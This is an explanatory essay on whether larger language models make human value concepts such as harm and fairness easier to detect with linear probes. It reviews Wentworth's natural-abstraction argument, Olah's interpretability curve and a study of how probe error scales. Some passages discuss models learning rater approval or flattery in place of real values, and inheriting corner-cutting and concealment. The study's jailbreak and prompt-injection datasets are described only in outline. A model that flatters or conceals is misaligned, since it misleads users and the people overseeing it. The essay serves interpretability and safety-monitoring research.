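# Does scaling make human value concepts easier to find inside AI models?

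## What it means to find a value concept inside a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It learns to do this from enormous collections of human writing, much of which concerns things people care about: who got hurt, whether a deal was fair, whether somebody lied. Information about these things helps the model predict text. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the difference can predict both replies better.

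AI safety researchers want to find such information inside the model. If they could read a model's concept of harm, they could use it to trigger an alarm while the model runs, and perhaps one day as a training target. Whether the search gets easier as models grow depends on what counts as finding a concept and what "easier" means.

### From text to activations

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step does further arithmetic on the result. The layer adds the output of both steps to the list, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in equations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into the probability that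 each token in its vocabulary comes next. The lists, one per token per layer, are the model's activations.

Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's list can draw on the whole text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats that position as the natural place to look for anything that depends on the full input. Other researchers average the lists over all tokens.

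The choice of layer also matters. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found surface features of a text in early layers, while more abstract properties were clearest in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two messages from a user who has taken Tylenol and feels great, identical except that the dose is 1,000 mg in one and 8,000 mg in the other. At the digit itself, the early layers showed no systematic difference in how strongly the activations represented terror. A difference appeared in later layers, once the model had combined the dose with the words around it.

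Scaling up a model can mean adding parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. More parameters usually bring more layers and more activations per layer. OLMo-2, an open family of models from the research institute Ai2, has a 1-billion-parameter version with 16 layers that each output 2,048 activations per token, and a 7-billion version with 32 layers that each output 4,096. The larger model therefore produces about 131,000 activations per token at its layer outputs, against about 33,000 in the smaller. Scaling up can also mean training on more tokens, which changes the parameters' values but not the model's shape. Compute, the total arithmetic of training, rises with both, so if concepts sharpen "with compute", the cause could be either.

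### Reading a concept with a linear probe

Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see harm in them. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. A positive score means "harm" and a negative one "no harm". The weights w also define the probe direction, the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest.

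Suppose a model had only two activations, and four labelled sentences produced these invented values:

| Sentence | Label | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver shoved the old man. | harm | (4, 1) | 3 |
| The driver thanked the old man. | no harm | (1, 1) | −3 |
| The nurse mocked the patient. | harm | (3, 7) | 1 |
| The nurse greeted the patient. | no harm | (2, 7) | −1 |

The simplest way to choose w is the difference in means, which is the average activation of the harm sentences minus the average activation of the others. The averages are (3.5, 4) and (1.5, 4), so w = (2, 0). Setting b = −5 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages and gives the scores in the last column, which are all on the correct side of zero.

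The method worked because the sentences form minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. The other activation follows the topic and is low for drivers and high for nurses. Each topic appears once under each label, so its effect cancels in the subtraction. If we trained on only the mocking nurse and the thankful driver, the difference in means would be (2, 6), which mostly detects nurses. It would rank the nurse who greets her patient far above the driver who shoves an old man.

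Principal component analysis, or PCA, does not use the labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In the example, the first component is the topic, which carries 88 per cent of the variation. PCA shows a concept clearly only when the concept dominates the data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, met this condition by building sets of simple statements that varied in little besides truth. In two sizes of the model LLaMA-2, the first two components visibly separated the true statements from the false ones.

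Most probes get their weights from logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to separate the labelled examples as cleanly as possible. This can yield a different direction from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where another feature overlaps with truth in activation space and varies across the data. Logistic regression then tilts w to reduce the interference, so w separates the examples well but no longer points along the truth direction. In their experiments, the two methods classified about equally well, but altering activations along the difference in means changed the model's answers more. The choice of method therefore matters when the goal is to find the direction itself rather than to build a working classifier.

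### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the boundary, so it depends on where the boundary sits. With b = −7 instead of −5, the probe above misses the mocking nurse and its accuracy drops to 75 per cent, although the order of the four scores has not changed. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the boundary. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harm example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Both versions of the probe have an AUROC of 1. A probe that detected only the topic would get 0.5, the same as guessing. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses probe error, which is one minus AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

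Real probes have far more than two weights, and often more weights than training examples. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concepts, among them care/harm and fairness/cheating, with 64 training sentences each. A probe on OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 weights and a constant. With that many weights, it can fit almost any labelling of 64 sentences, including a random one, so it has to be judged on sentences it wasn't trained on. He also retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of its data to check whether the direction stayed about the same. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes another check, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

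Comparing model sizes is complicated because a probe on a wider model has more weights, and the wider model may also represent the concept better. Comparisons between training stages of a single model avoid this problem because the width stays fixed.

A probe can score perfectly on unseen text and still respond to an attribute unrelated to the concept, as Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N indicate an unrelated attribute in the same way. Suppose one probe outputs T and another outputs T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Both rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but the second probe's output also changes with N.

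The effect is large in practice. Klein trained probes to detect whether service was good or bad, using restaurant reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 per cent of the time. On one model, several probes had statistically equivalent AUROC, but rewriting only the remarks about food moved their "service" scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between bad and good service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of this effect, though less of it for the restaurant reviews than for Klein's other datasets.

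Researchers usually break such correlations with minimal pairs. Wu and Wei took harmful requests from public datasets, had the model Claude rewrite them as a real person might type them, and paired each with a harmless version. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" notes with "stage money". They also tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, so that later pairs could use those words in the other kind.

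### Concepts as directions

All of this assumes that a concept lies along a direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularised in 2022. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as a sum. If a text involves concepts C₁ to Cₙ, with vectors c₁ to cₙ, then the model's representation of the text is h = c₁ + … + cₙ. A probe recovers one concept by measuring how far h extends along the matching direction. The vectors need not be at right angles, and a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition.

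The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is that models represent some features as directions. Lee and colleagues complain that nothing could refute it, since any failure can count as an exception. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

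Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained to play the board game Othello, probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent, because the model represented stones relative to the player whose turn it was, not by colour. Similarly, if a probe for fairness fails, the model may lack the concept, or it may separate fair from unfair differently from the labels.

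### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but it cannot show that the model uses that information. Researchers train the probe on copied activations after the model is trained, and nothing in the model depends on the probe's output. In the toy example, the probe would score just as well if later layers ignored the harm number and used only the topic number.

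*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example of probes reading information that a model barely relies on. The models process strings of nested brackets, and probes can read nesting depth, a distance within the structure, and which bracket is currently open from their activations. Performance barely changed when the directions for depth and distance were deleted, but it collapsed when the model's access to the open bracket was blocked.

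The same gap appears in ordinary language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into smaller components. Some of the components that the probe weighted heavily also strongly influenced the model's answers, and removing these flipped up to 27 per cent of its true-or-false replies. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. Researchers can establish that a model uses a concept only by intervening in this way, changing the activations and observing the output.

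### Three different objects of search

Researchers who report finding "values" in a model may have found any of three things.

A human value concept is the model's representation of something people care about morally. Reblitz-Richardson looked for such representations by pairing sentences that had moral content with neutral ones of similar length and topic. The probe detects what a text is about, regardless of who wrote it or what the model does next.

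Developers or annotators create a safety label such as "harmful request" for a particular purpose, and it only partly overlaps with the concept of harm. "The driver shoved the old man" describes harm but is not a request, while the question about printers describes no injury. Wu and Wei's policy-violation task is designed to separate the label from the concept. It presents the same content once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it does not break, so a probe that detects only how harmful the content is must fail.

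Researchers can also probe for a model's own preferences, which are distinct from the concepts it represents. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which ones it chose, and trained a probe to predict how strongly it favoured each. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below matched benign ones, but 1.15 points above them when a prompt gave the model an "evil" persona. A comparison probe on a separate model that only encodes the content of text scored the harmful tasks lower in both conditions. So the probe on Gemma seems to track what the current persona favours rather than harm itself. A team that trained it on the default assistant and used it as a harm detector would not see the error until the persona changed.

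The concept and the preference can still influence each other. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion concepts and task preferences separately in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that adding the "hostile" vector to the activations for an activity lowered the model's preference for it. But we can't infer that a model disfavours harm just because it understands harm well.

### Six senses of "easier to find"

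A claim that scale makes value concepts easier to find could mean any of the following, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others.

1. Lower error. With plenty of labels, a probe on the larger or longer-trained model ranks unseen examples more accurately. Two probes with equal error can still differ in fragility, meaning how little random noise in the activations makes them fail.
2. Fewer labels. The probe reaches a given error from a smaller set of examples. Wu and Wei measured this by training probes on anything from 32 labels to a million.
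3. Better transfer. A probe trained on one kind of text keeps working on another, as when Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about cities and tested on other subjects.
4. Greater concentration. A few directions or layers carry the concept, where a smaller model might spread it over many.
5. Closeness to the human concept. The model's representation draws the distinctions that people draw. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for this by running PCA on their emotion vectors: the first component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.
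6. A causal role in behaviour. Steering, which means changing the activations along the probe direction, changes what the model does in the way the concept would predict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to directions for care, fairness and other moral concepts, and reports that steering along them reliably shifts the model's moral outputs.

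## Why better world models might make values easier to locate, and why they might not

The main argument that scale should help predates most of the experiments. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what would happen if deep learning continued with more data and computing power but no breakthrough in safety. He saw a small chance that this would produce an AI that pursues human values. Half of his argument is about what is inside a model that predicts people well, and researchers can check that half with probes.

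### Wentworth's argument

The first premise is that any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values in some form. Wentworth's extreme case is a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict what they say, buy and fight over, so it would contain all the information about their values. But finding those values would require a rule for translating molecules into values, which Wentworth calls the embedding and thinks is the hard part to specify. A linear probe would not find the values in such a simulation, however accurate its predictions.

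The premise applies only to models that have to predict people. A system could design excellent fusion reactors without having any concept of fairness. Language models do have to predict people, because people wrote their training data.

The second premise is that a realistic model will have a simple embedding of values. Wentworth starts with trees. A molecular simulation of a forest has the same problem as the simulation of people, yet researchers keep finding neural networks in which a single neuron, or a direction in the activations of a few neurons, responds to trees. Since this happens across different architectures and datasets, he looks for the cause in trees themselves. He suggests that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of whatever about a tree matters for predicting things far away from it. A system that lacks the capacity to track every leaf will track the summary.

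"Human" should qualify for the same reason. Wentworth expects the summary of a human to include their values, roughly as the summary of a tree includes its branching pattern. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values, though he didn't expect it to be as simple as one neuron. He also worried that researchers might come across the right structure and not recognise it, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object a person's values are.

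Some recent evidence fits this premise. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on abstract descriptions of ten values, and across six open models the probes also detected those values in concrete stories. But Wentworth's argument requires models to represent what people want overall, which is much more than recognising which of ten named values a story involves.

The third premise is that later training can lead the model to use its concept of human values. Any data about what people want is a proxy. Ratings, for example, record what raters approved of, which is not always what is good for people. Normally a system trained hard on a proxy learns the proxy, but Wentworth hoped that the ratings would be too noisy for that. If the model already has a simple concept of human values, using it is an easy way to score well, and the noise may hide the finer pattern of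 how the raters behave. The data must therefore be accurate enough to lead training to the values concept but still too noisy for the model to learn the raters' behaviour instead. Wentworth conceded that a level of data quality that meets both conditions may not exist. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, assuming that the second premise holds.

Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 per cent, and his overall figure was about 10 per cent. This is the chance that ordinary training produces an AI that pursues human values. He roughly halved it for the long run, because that AI would then have to align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that the first AI really did pursue human values. The 70 per cent estimate is the relevant one for whether the concept is there to find.

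In a later review of the post, a reader restated the argument in terms of labels. Learning a complicated distinction from raw data takes many labelled examples, but if a model has already learned concepts in which the distinction is simple, a few are enough. Another reader gave the everyday example of someone who doesn't speak your language pointing at two power outlets in turn. You conclude that they mean power outlets and don't even think of "places to keep a screwdriver away from", although it fits both examples equally well. Wentworth accepted the restatement about labels, which turns his argument into a prediction about the second sense of "easier", namely that better predictors should need fewer labels.

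### What makes an abstraction natural

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system. The second is that people's everyday concepts are those summaries. The third is that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

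His simplest example is a gas, which he pictures as many balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where the balls are, so knowing where they started soon stops helping to predict what the gas will do. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are still useful, because collisions don't change them. These quantities determine the temperature and pressure. A physicist, an alien and a neural network that all had to predict the gas would therefore end up using the same three.

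In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell gave the idea a mathematical form with two conditions. The variable has to mediate between parts of the system, so that once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part by observing another. It also has to be redundant, so that you can still work it out without observing some of the parts. Temperature meets both conditions. Once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules on the right of the box by observing those on the left, and a thermometer at either end gives the same reading. They prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteeing that two learners' concepts translate into each other, at least in principle.

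In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth wrote that he is fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which differ between cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. But his argument only requires values to be simple to express once a model has the natural concepts. Values might be a short addition to "person", "pain" and "promise", even if aliens with those concepts would not form the concept of human values.

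The answer probably depends on the value. Physical harm seems fairly close to the temperature of a gas, because you can infer it from many different signs. For example, you can infer a broken leg from how a person walks, what the doctor writes or whether they turn up for work. Fairness is harder, because two people can know every fact about a deal and still disagree about whether it was fair. But whether people thought a deal was fair predicts the complaints, resentment and lawsuits that appear in human writing, so tracking these judgements should help a model predict text. Fairness is therefore a natural concept in a weaker sense than temperature, because it is natural relative to a world full of people.

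*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on LessWrong, proposes that concepts may converge when learners share data and pressures, and diverge when those change. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, met the same need with a different shape. The post's example is image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but confidently label an apple as a toaster after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. Researchers who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once got concepts much closer to human ones, so the agreement depended on a detail of the design. A model's concept of goodness could likewise match ours on almost every text anyone has tried, but fail once someone optimises hard against it. The post leaves open whether goodness is like this.

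AI researchers davidad and Gabriel Alfour debated whether there is a natural abstraction of good in a 2026 *Dialogue*. Davidad believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models grasped what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values. Alfour replies that no human or machine has discovered such an abstraction. He says that if morality were like calculus, there would be a canonical definition and whole classes of moral problems with known solutions. Davidad answers that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

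Neither Davidad nor Alfour has measurements. Davidad says his confidence returned over the past year as he talked to language models about the subject, and Alfour thinks such conversations shape the person at least as much as they inform him. Their dispute matters less for probing than Alfour's view that models can understand *our understanding* of good more easily than good itself. A probe trained on human labels is meant to detect our understanding, so value probes could improve with every generation of models even if Alfour is right about morality.

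### Olah's curve

Wentworth's argument implies that a model needs the concept of values only in the range where it is strong enough to predict people but too weak to simulate their molecules. Wentworth dismisses the upper limit because no real system will come near it any time soon. Chris Olah, who has led interpretability research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, suspected that the range might end much earlier.

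Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported Olah's view that as models get stronger, their readability falls, rises, then falls again. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are readable because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, which Olah explained by saying that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp. Around human level, models become harder to read again because their concepts, though still crisp, are no longer human ones.

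If the curve held for language models, it would come close to showing that scale helps up to a point. But the evidence for it is weak. Hubinger's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters, so greater size can't explain why its concepts are clearer.

Olah commented on the curve under a LessWrong post titled *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and he asked people not to take it too seriously. It was based on informal observations of vision models. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are easier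 still. Olah suggested several possible causes besides limited capacity: models that overfit their data may learn less readable features, later models may have less superposition, or the pattern may be a quirk of the vision models he studied. One of the comments links to a paper titled *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, so the trend is in doubt even for vision models.

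Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve holds for language at all. The same post quotes him pointing out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which is "completely unlike images". The post raises the possibility that this still fits the curve, with one-layer transformers on the readable left side and today's large models somewhere in the confused middle. That is possible, but the curve rules out little because its horizontal axis has no scale.

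Olah thinks superposition is the main influence in language models, and scaling may or may not reduce it. A wider model might use its extra room to give each concept a cleaner direction of its own, or to store many more concepts packed just as tightly. Nanda uses "easier to interpret" to mean understanding what the whole model computes, which is more than a probe requires. A large model could be impossible to understand as a whole and still have a harm direction that a probe can find with a few dozen labeled examples.

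### Would a stronger learner keep our concepts?

Some people expect the fall at the end of the curve without relying on the rest of it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is over natural abstractions. As Wentworth reads him, Yudkowsky expects AI to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagree more about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at a chosen concept, even when the AI has that concept.

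In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo suggests that AI is more likely to replace some human concepts than others. Everyday perceptual concepts seem safe, because there may be no better way to recognize dogs reliably than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts seem much less safe, since people themselves keep replacing them. Our fundamental physics has changed since the ancient Greeks, while our idea of a dog hardly has. A third kind of concept exists for a particular activity, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would invent without first having the game. Del Rivo expects advanced systems to produce many new concepts of this third kind.

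Del Rivo doesn't say where moral concepts belong, and they seem to be spread across his groups. Pain and injury are close to the group that includes dogs. Fairness is partly like a pawn, because it depends on rules that people hold one another to. "Wellbeing", as philosophers and economists use the term, is partly a theory, and a stronger learner might well have a better theory of it.

There is a good reply for models trained on text. Even if a system finds a better theory of wellbeing, people will go on writing about wellbeing in the old sense, and the system still has to predict what they write. It may add its own concepts without losing ours, much as a chemist who knows about H₂O still understands someone who asks for water. This should keep the human concept readable, but it doesn't ensure that the system uses that concept in its own decisions. The reply also weakens as models spend more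 of their training on tasks other than predicting human text. Hubinger instead thought the fall came from assuming an unaided human reader, and that a person working with AI tools might keep up.

### The near-miss objection

A more immediate worry applies to current models. A model that predicts people extremely well will have a concept of human values, but it will also have concepts of what people *say* they value, probably several for different groups, and of what raters approve of. Because labels come from people, these other concepts will often match the labels better than the values themselves do. Readers raised this with Wentworth soon after he published, and he agreed. This worry was why he gave the third step only a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

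Suppose raters label a chatbot's replies as good or bad for the user, and 3 per cent of the replies are flattery, which the raters label good even though the user would be better off without it. With 10 labels, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the replies is flattery, in which case "good for the user" and "raters approve" fit the labels equally well. With 100 labels, that chance drops to 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of the time, "raters approve" fits better and is the concept we find, so more data has made the wrong answer more likely. Random errors in the ratings make the difference in fit harder to detect, which is why Wentworth wanted noisy data, but with enough labels we can detect it anyway.

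In one respect, scale makes it harder to tell whether a probe has found human values or only human approval. A model too weak to represent approval separately has only one candidate for the probe to find, however blurred, while a stronger model has several sharp ones, and the probe can settle on any of them and still have an excellent AUROC. The conditions for a natural latent don't prevent this. If the raters share a taste for flattery, that taste is part of what their ratings have in common, so a learner that finds the common factor will include it.

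A finding in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) fits this worry. Most of the leading models it profiles are far from the human average and closest to a socially endorsed extreme that describes only 10.5 per cent of respondents to the World Values Survey. This is only indirect evidence about what the models' activations contain, because it concerns the values they express.

The objection is serious. The near misses agree with the real concept on most texts, but researchers can collect texts on which they disagree, such as flattery that harms the user or unpopular advice that helps. This approach largely worked for Klein's probes. It may work even better with a stronger model, because sharply separate concepts are easier to tell apart once the data distinguish them. However, somebody has to think of the near miss first. Flattery is an obvious one, but there may be others that no labeller would notice.

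### Values that are plural or still changing

The phrase "human values" may also not refer to anything definite enough to find. One reader of *Alignment By Default* distinguished two meanings. The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after a very long period of reflection. The reader said he could see ten examples of this and not know what they had in common, which suggests that it would be hard to train a probe on it. The second is what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. A model of text will certainly learn this meaning, with no need for natural abstractions, but the reader called it a horrific mess of contradictions.

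Human values are also harder to locate because they change over time. Our present values don't settle every situation, as disagreements among moral philosophers show, and an AI fixed on them might diverge from people's values as the world changes. An AI could instead aim at present values plus the process by which people revise them, but that target is more complicated and less likely to be a natural abstraction. Some researchers who accept this would have an AI aim at "being helpful", which seems a more natural concept and leaves the revising to people.

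These points are strong reasons not to look for a single direction that represents everything people value. They matter much less when looking for harm or honesty, where people disagree mostly about borderline cases and a probe can be very accurate on the many cases where nearly everyone agrees. Disagreement still limits measured accuracy, though. If people split 60 to 40 over whether a deal was fair, even the best probe can only match the majority, so it will disagree with four labellers in ten.

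### Law's version of alignment by default

Harry Law (2026), in the Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?*, uses Wentworth's phrase "alignment by default" for an argument that starts from language and doesn't depend on natural abstractions. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception. A model that predicts what comes after a promise or an accusation has to learn these relations. Law doubts that a model could learn the literal meaning of words without the norms for using them, or that it could learn both and be indifferent to the norms. He grants that telling a threat from a request is far from knowing what is fair, but he suspects that the two lie on a continuum.

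On this view, training a model as an assistant mostly selects from what it learned earlier. Law expects this effect to grow with scale, since larger models learn "richer and more structured representations of human norms". If so, some improvements in behaviour should come without extra alignment work.

Law's evidence is more about what models learn in pre-training than about the effect of scale. He cites a study from March 2026 that compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted human choices in strategic games. When players met repeatedly and could return favours or retaliate, the base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. In one-off games, the post-trained models did better. So pre-training captures a good deal about how people treat one another, but the study compared kinds of training, not model sizes. Law also names two findings that would count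 against his view, but neither involves scale. One is base models whose tendency towards human behaviour didn't depend on how a prompt was framed, and the other is an agent that post-training could align just as easily without any human data. He admits that when a newer Claude behaves better than an older one, nobody can say how much is due to richer pre-training and how much to better curation or later training. Probing base models of several sizes would avoid that confusion, since they have had no later training.

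Law considers the objection that a model can represent human norms without following them, just as an actor can play saints and villains equally well without being a saint. He agrees but replies that this knowledge of norms makes later training possible. He also expects models to inherit corner-cutting and concealment along with everything else. This does not make concepts harder to find, because a probe for harm needs a model that represents cruelty as clearly as kindness.

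### What each view predicts

None of these sources contains predictions for probes, so the entries here are inferences from their arguments. "Near misses" refers to the view that stronger models mainly add rival concepts.

| Sense of "easier" | Natural abstraction (Wentworth) | Olah's curve | Near misses | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower error | Yes | Yes, until about human level | Yes, but partly by detecting approval | Yes |
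| Fewer labels | Yes, the central prediction | Yes, until about human level | Fewer to fit the labels, more to single out the value | Yes |
| Better transfer | Yes, because the concept follows the world and not the dataset | Yes, until about human level | No, where approval and value part | Yes, within the range of human writing |
| Greater concentration | Yes, a simple embedding | Yes, even for alien concepts | No, several overlapping directions | No clear prediction |
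| Closeness to the human concept | Yes for people and pain, doubtful for values | Rises, then falls | Closer to what people say they value | Yes, vices included |
| Causal role in behaviour | Only if later training attaches to it | No prediction | The model may act on approval instead | Yes, already in base models |

On all four views, probes on better models should have lower error and need fewer labels, at least while the models are below human level. Good results in that range are the easiest to get, but they would do little to decide between the views. It would be more informative if probe error on harm or fairness stayed flat while models became much better at predicting text, because that would cast doubt on Wentworth's second premise and Law's expectation about scale.

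Transfer distinguishes the views better, provided that values and approval differ in the new texts. A probe trained on stories may work equally well on news reports and still be detecting what people approve of, since approval carries over just as well. Nanda's doubt applies most to concentration. If larger language models add concepts as fast as they gain room for them, a value could become less neatly localised even as probes read it more accurately. Wentworth and Olah would then both have been wrong about the form in which it appears.

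## How probe error falls with model size and with the number of labels

The views in the previous section all predict that probes on larger models should make fewer errors and need fewer labels, at least below human level. Wu and Wei tested both predictions in October 2026. They used 20 open base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and 13 models from Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. They trained probes on each model with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million. Two short formulas fit most of the results.

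### Six datasets and two probes

Wu and Wei built their own data because the public datasets were too easy. They checked 14 public safety datasets with a classifier that only counts words, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of them, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels. Larger models have little room to improve on such data, so researchers who relied on it could wrongly conclude that scale makes no difference.

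The six new datasets each contain more than a million examples, in minimal pairs:

- **Truth:** a fact from the database Wikidata, such as which army somebody served in, and a false version with the answer swapped.
- **Sycophancy:** a user asserts a true or false claim and the assistant agrees. The label is whether the claim was false.
- **Policy violation:** the same content, shown once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't break.
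- **General harm:** a harmful request and a harmless twin. In the median pair, the twin changes seven words.
- **Jailbreak:** the same kind of requests, wrapped in text meant to make a model comply or written in a simple code.
- **Prompt injection:** the same kind of requests, hidden in an email, web page or other document that an AI agent reads.

Each probe is tested on 36,000 held-out examples, but the test is stricter for some datasets than for others. For truth, Wu and Wei split the data by relation, so a probe might be trained on statements about birthplaces and political parties, then tested on statements about who is married to whom. For general harm, they split the data only by pair. They wrote more than 500,000 pairs from about 184,000 requests, so one rewording of a request can be in the training set and another in the test set. A low error on general harm is therefore weak evidence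 that a probe would work on kinds of harm missing from the training data.

They also compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe that reads one token at one layer. The all-layer probe, which they call CC++, comes from earlier work at Anthropic on monitoring. It scores every token using the activations of all layers at once, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and uses the highest smoothed score for the whole text. On the 7-billion Qwen2.5 model it has 100,352 weights, against 3,584 for the last-token probe. The numbers below are for the all-layer probe unless otherwise noted.

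### The size law

On truth judgement with a million labels, probe error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. When Wu and Wei plotted error against size with both axes on a log scale, the seven points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means that log E = log A − α log N, which is the same as

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at one billion and α is the steepness of the fall. The two end points already give a rough value for α. Size rises by a factor of 148 and error falls by a factor of 3.2, so α is about ln 3.2 / ln 148 = 0.23. The best fit through all seven points gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, and no model is more than 0.012 away from it.

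Probe error falls slowly as models grow. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, so halving it takes a model about 2^(1/0.22) ≈ 23 times larger. With plenty of labels, the lowest error for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 0.10. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 160 billion parameters, and reducing it to a tenth of its value, 0.01, would take a model about 35,000 times larger than the 7-billion-parameter one.

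Each doubling of scale removes about the same share of the remaining error. The same results look like saturation in AUROC because the score climbs from 0.82 to 0.94 and the curve flattens as it nears 1. Wu and Wei also tried formulas with a minimum error that scale cannot remove. The best-fitting minimum was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation. Probe error must eventually stop falling if some labels are wrong, but there is no sign of this up to 72 billion parameters.

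The truth probes may have improved with model size because larger models have learned more facts, rather than because their concept of truth is clearer. Many of the statements are about obscure people and places, and a probe can't detect whether a statement is true if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. The sycophancy data partly control for this, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that a small Qwen model classified correctly in both the true and the false version. Error fell even faster on these data, by a factor of 0.75 per doubling. But only about one pair in eight passed the filter, and random guessing would have passed one in four, so some of the facts may have passed by chance.

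### The label law

With few labels, every probe is close to guessing, with an error near 0.5. As labels are added, the error falls towards the floor E(N). Wu and Wei describe this fall with a single number for each model, D₀, which is the number of labels at which the error has fallen halfway from 0.5 to the floor. With D labels, the fraction of the fall that remains is D₀/(D + D₀), so a tenth remains at nine times D₀.

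D₀ tends to be smaller for larger models. On a log-log plot its slope against size is −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15, so Wu and Wei set D₀ = B/√N, with B = 3,400 for every size. Putting this into the fraction and multiplying top and bottom by √N gives the label law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

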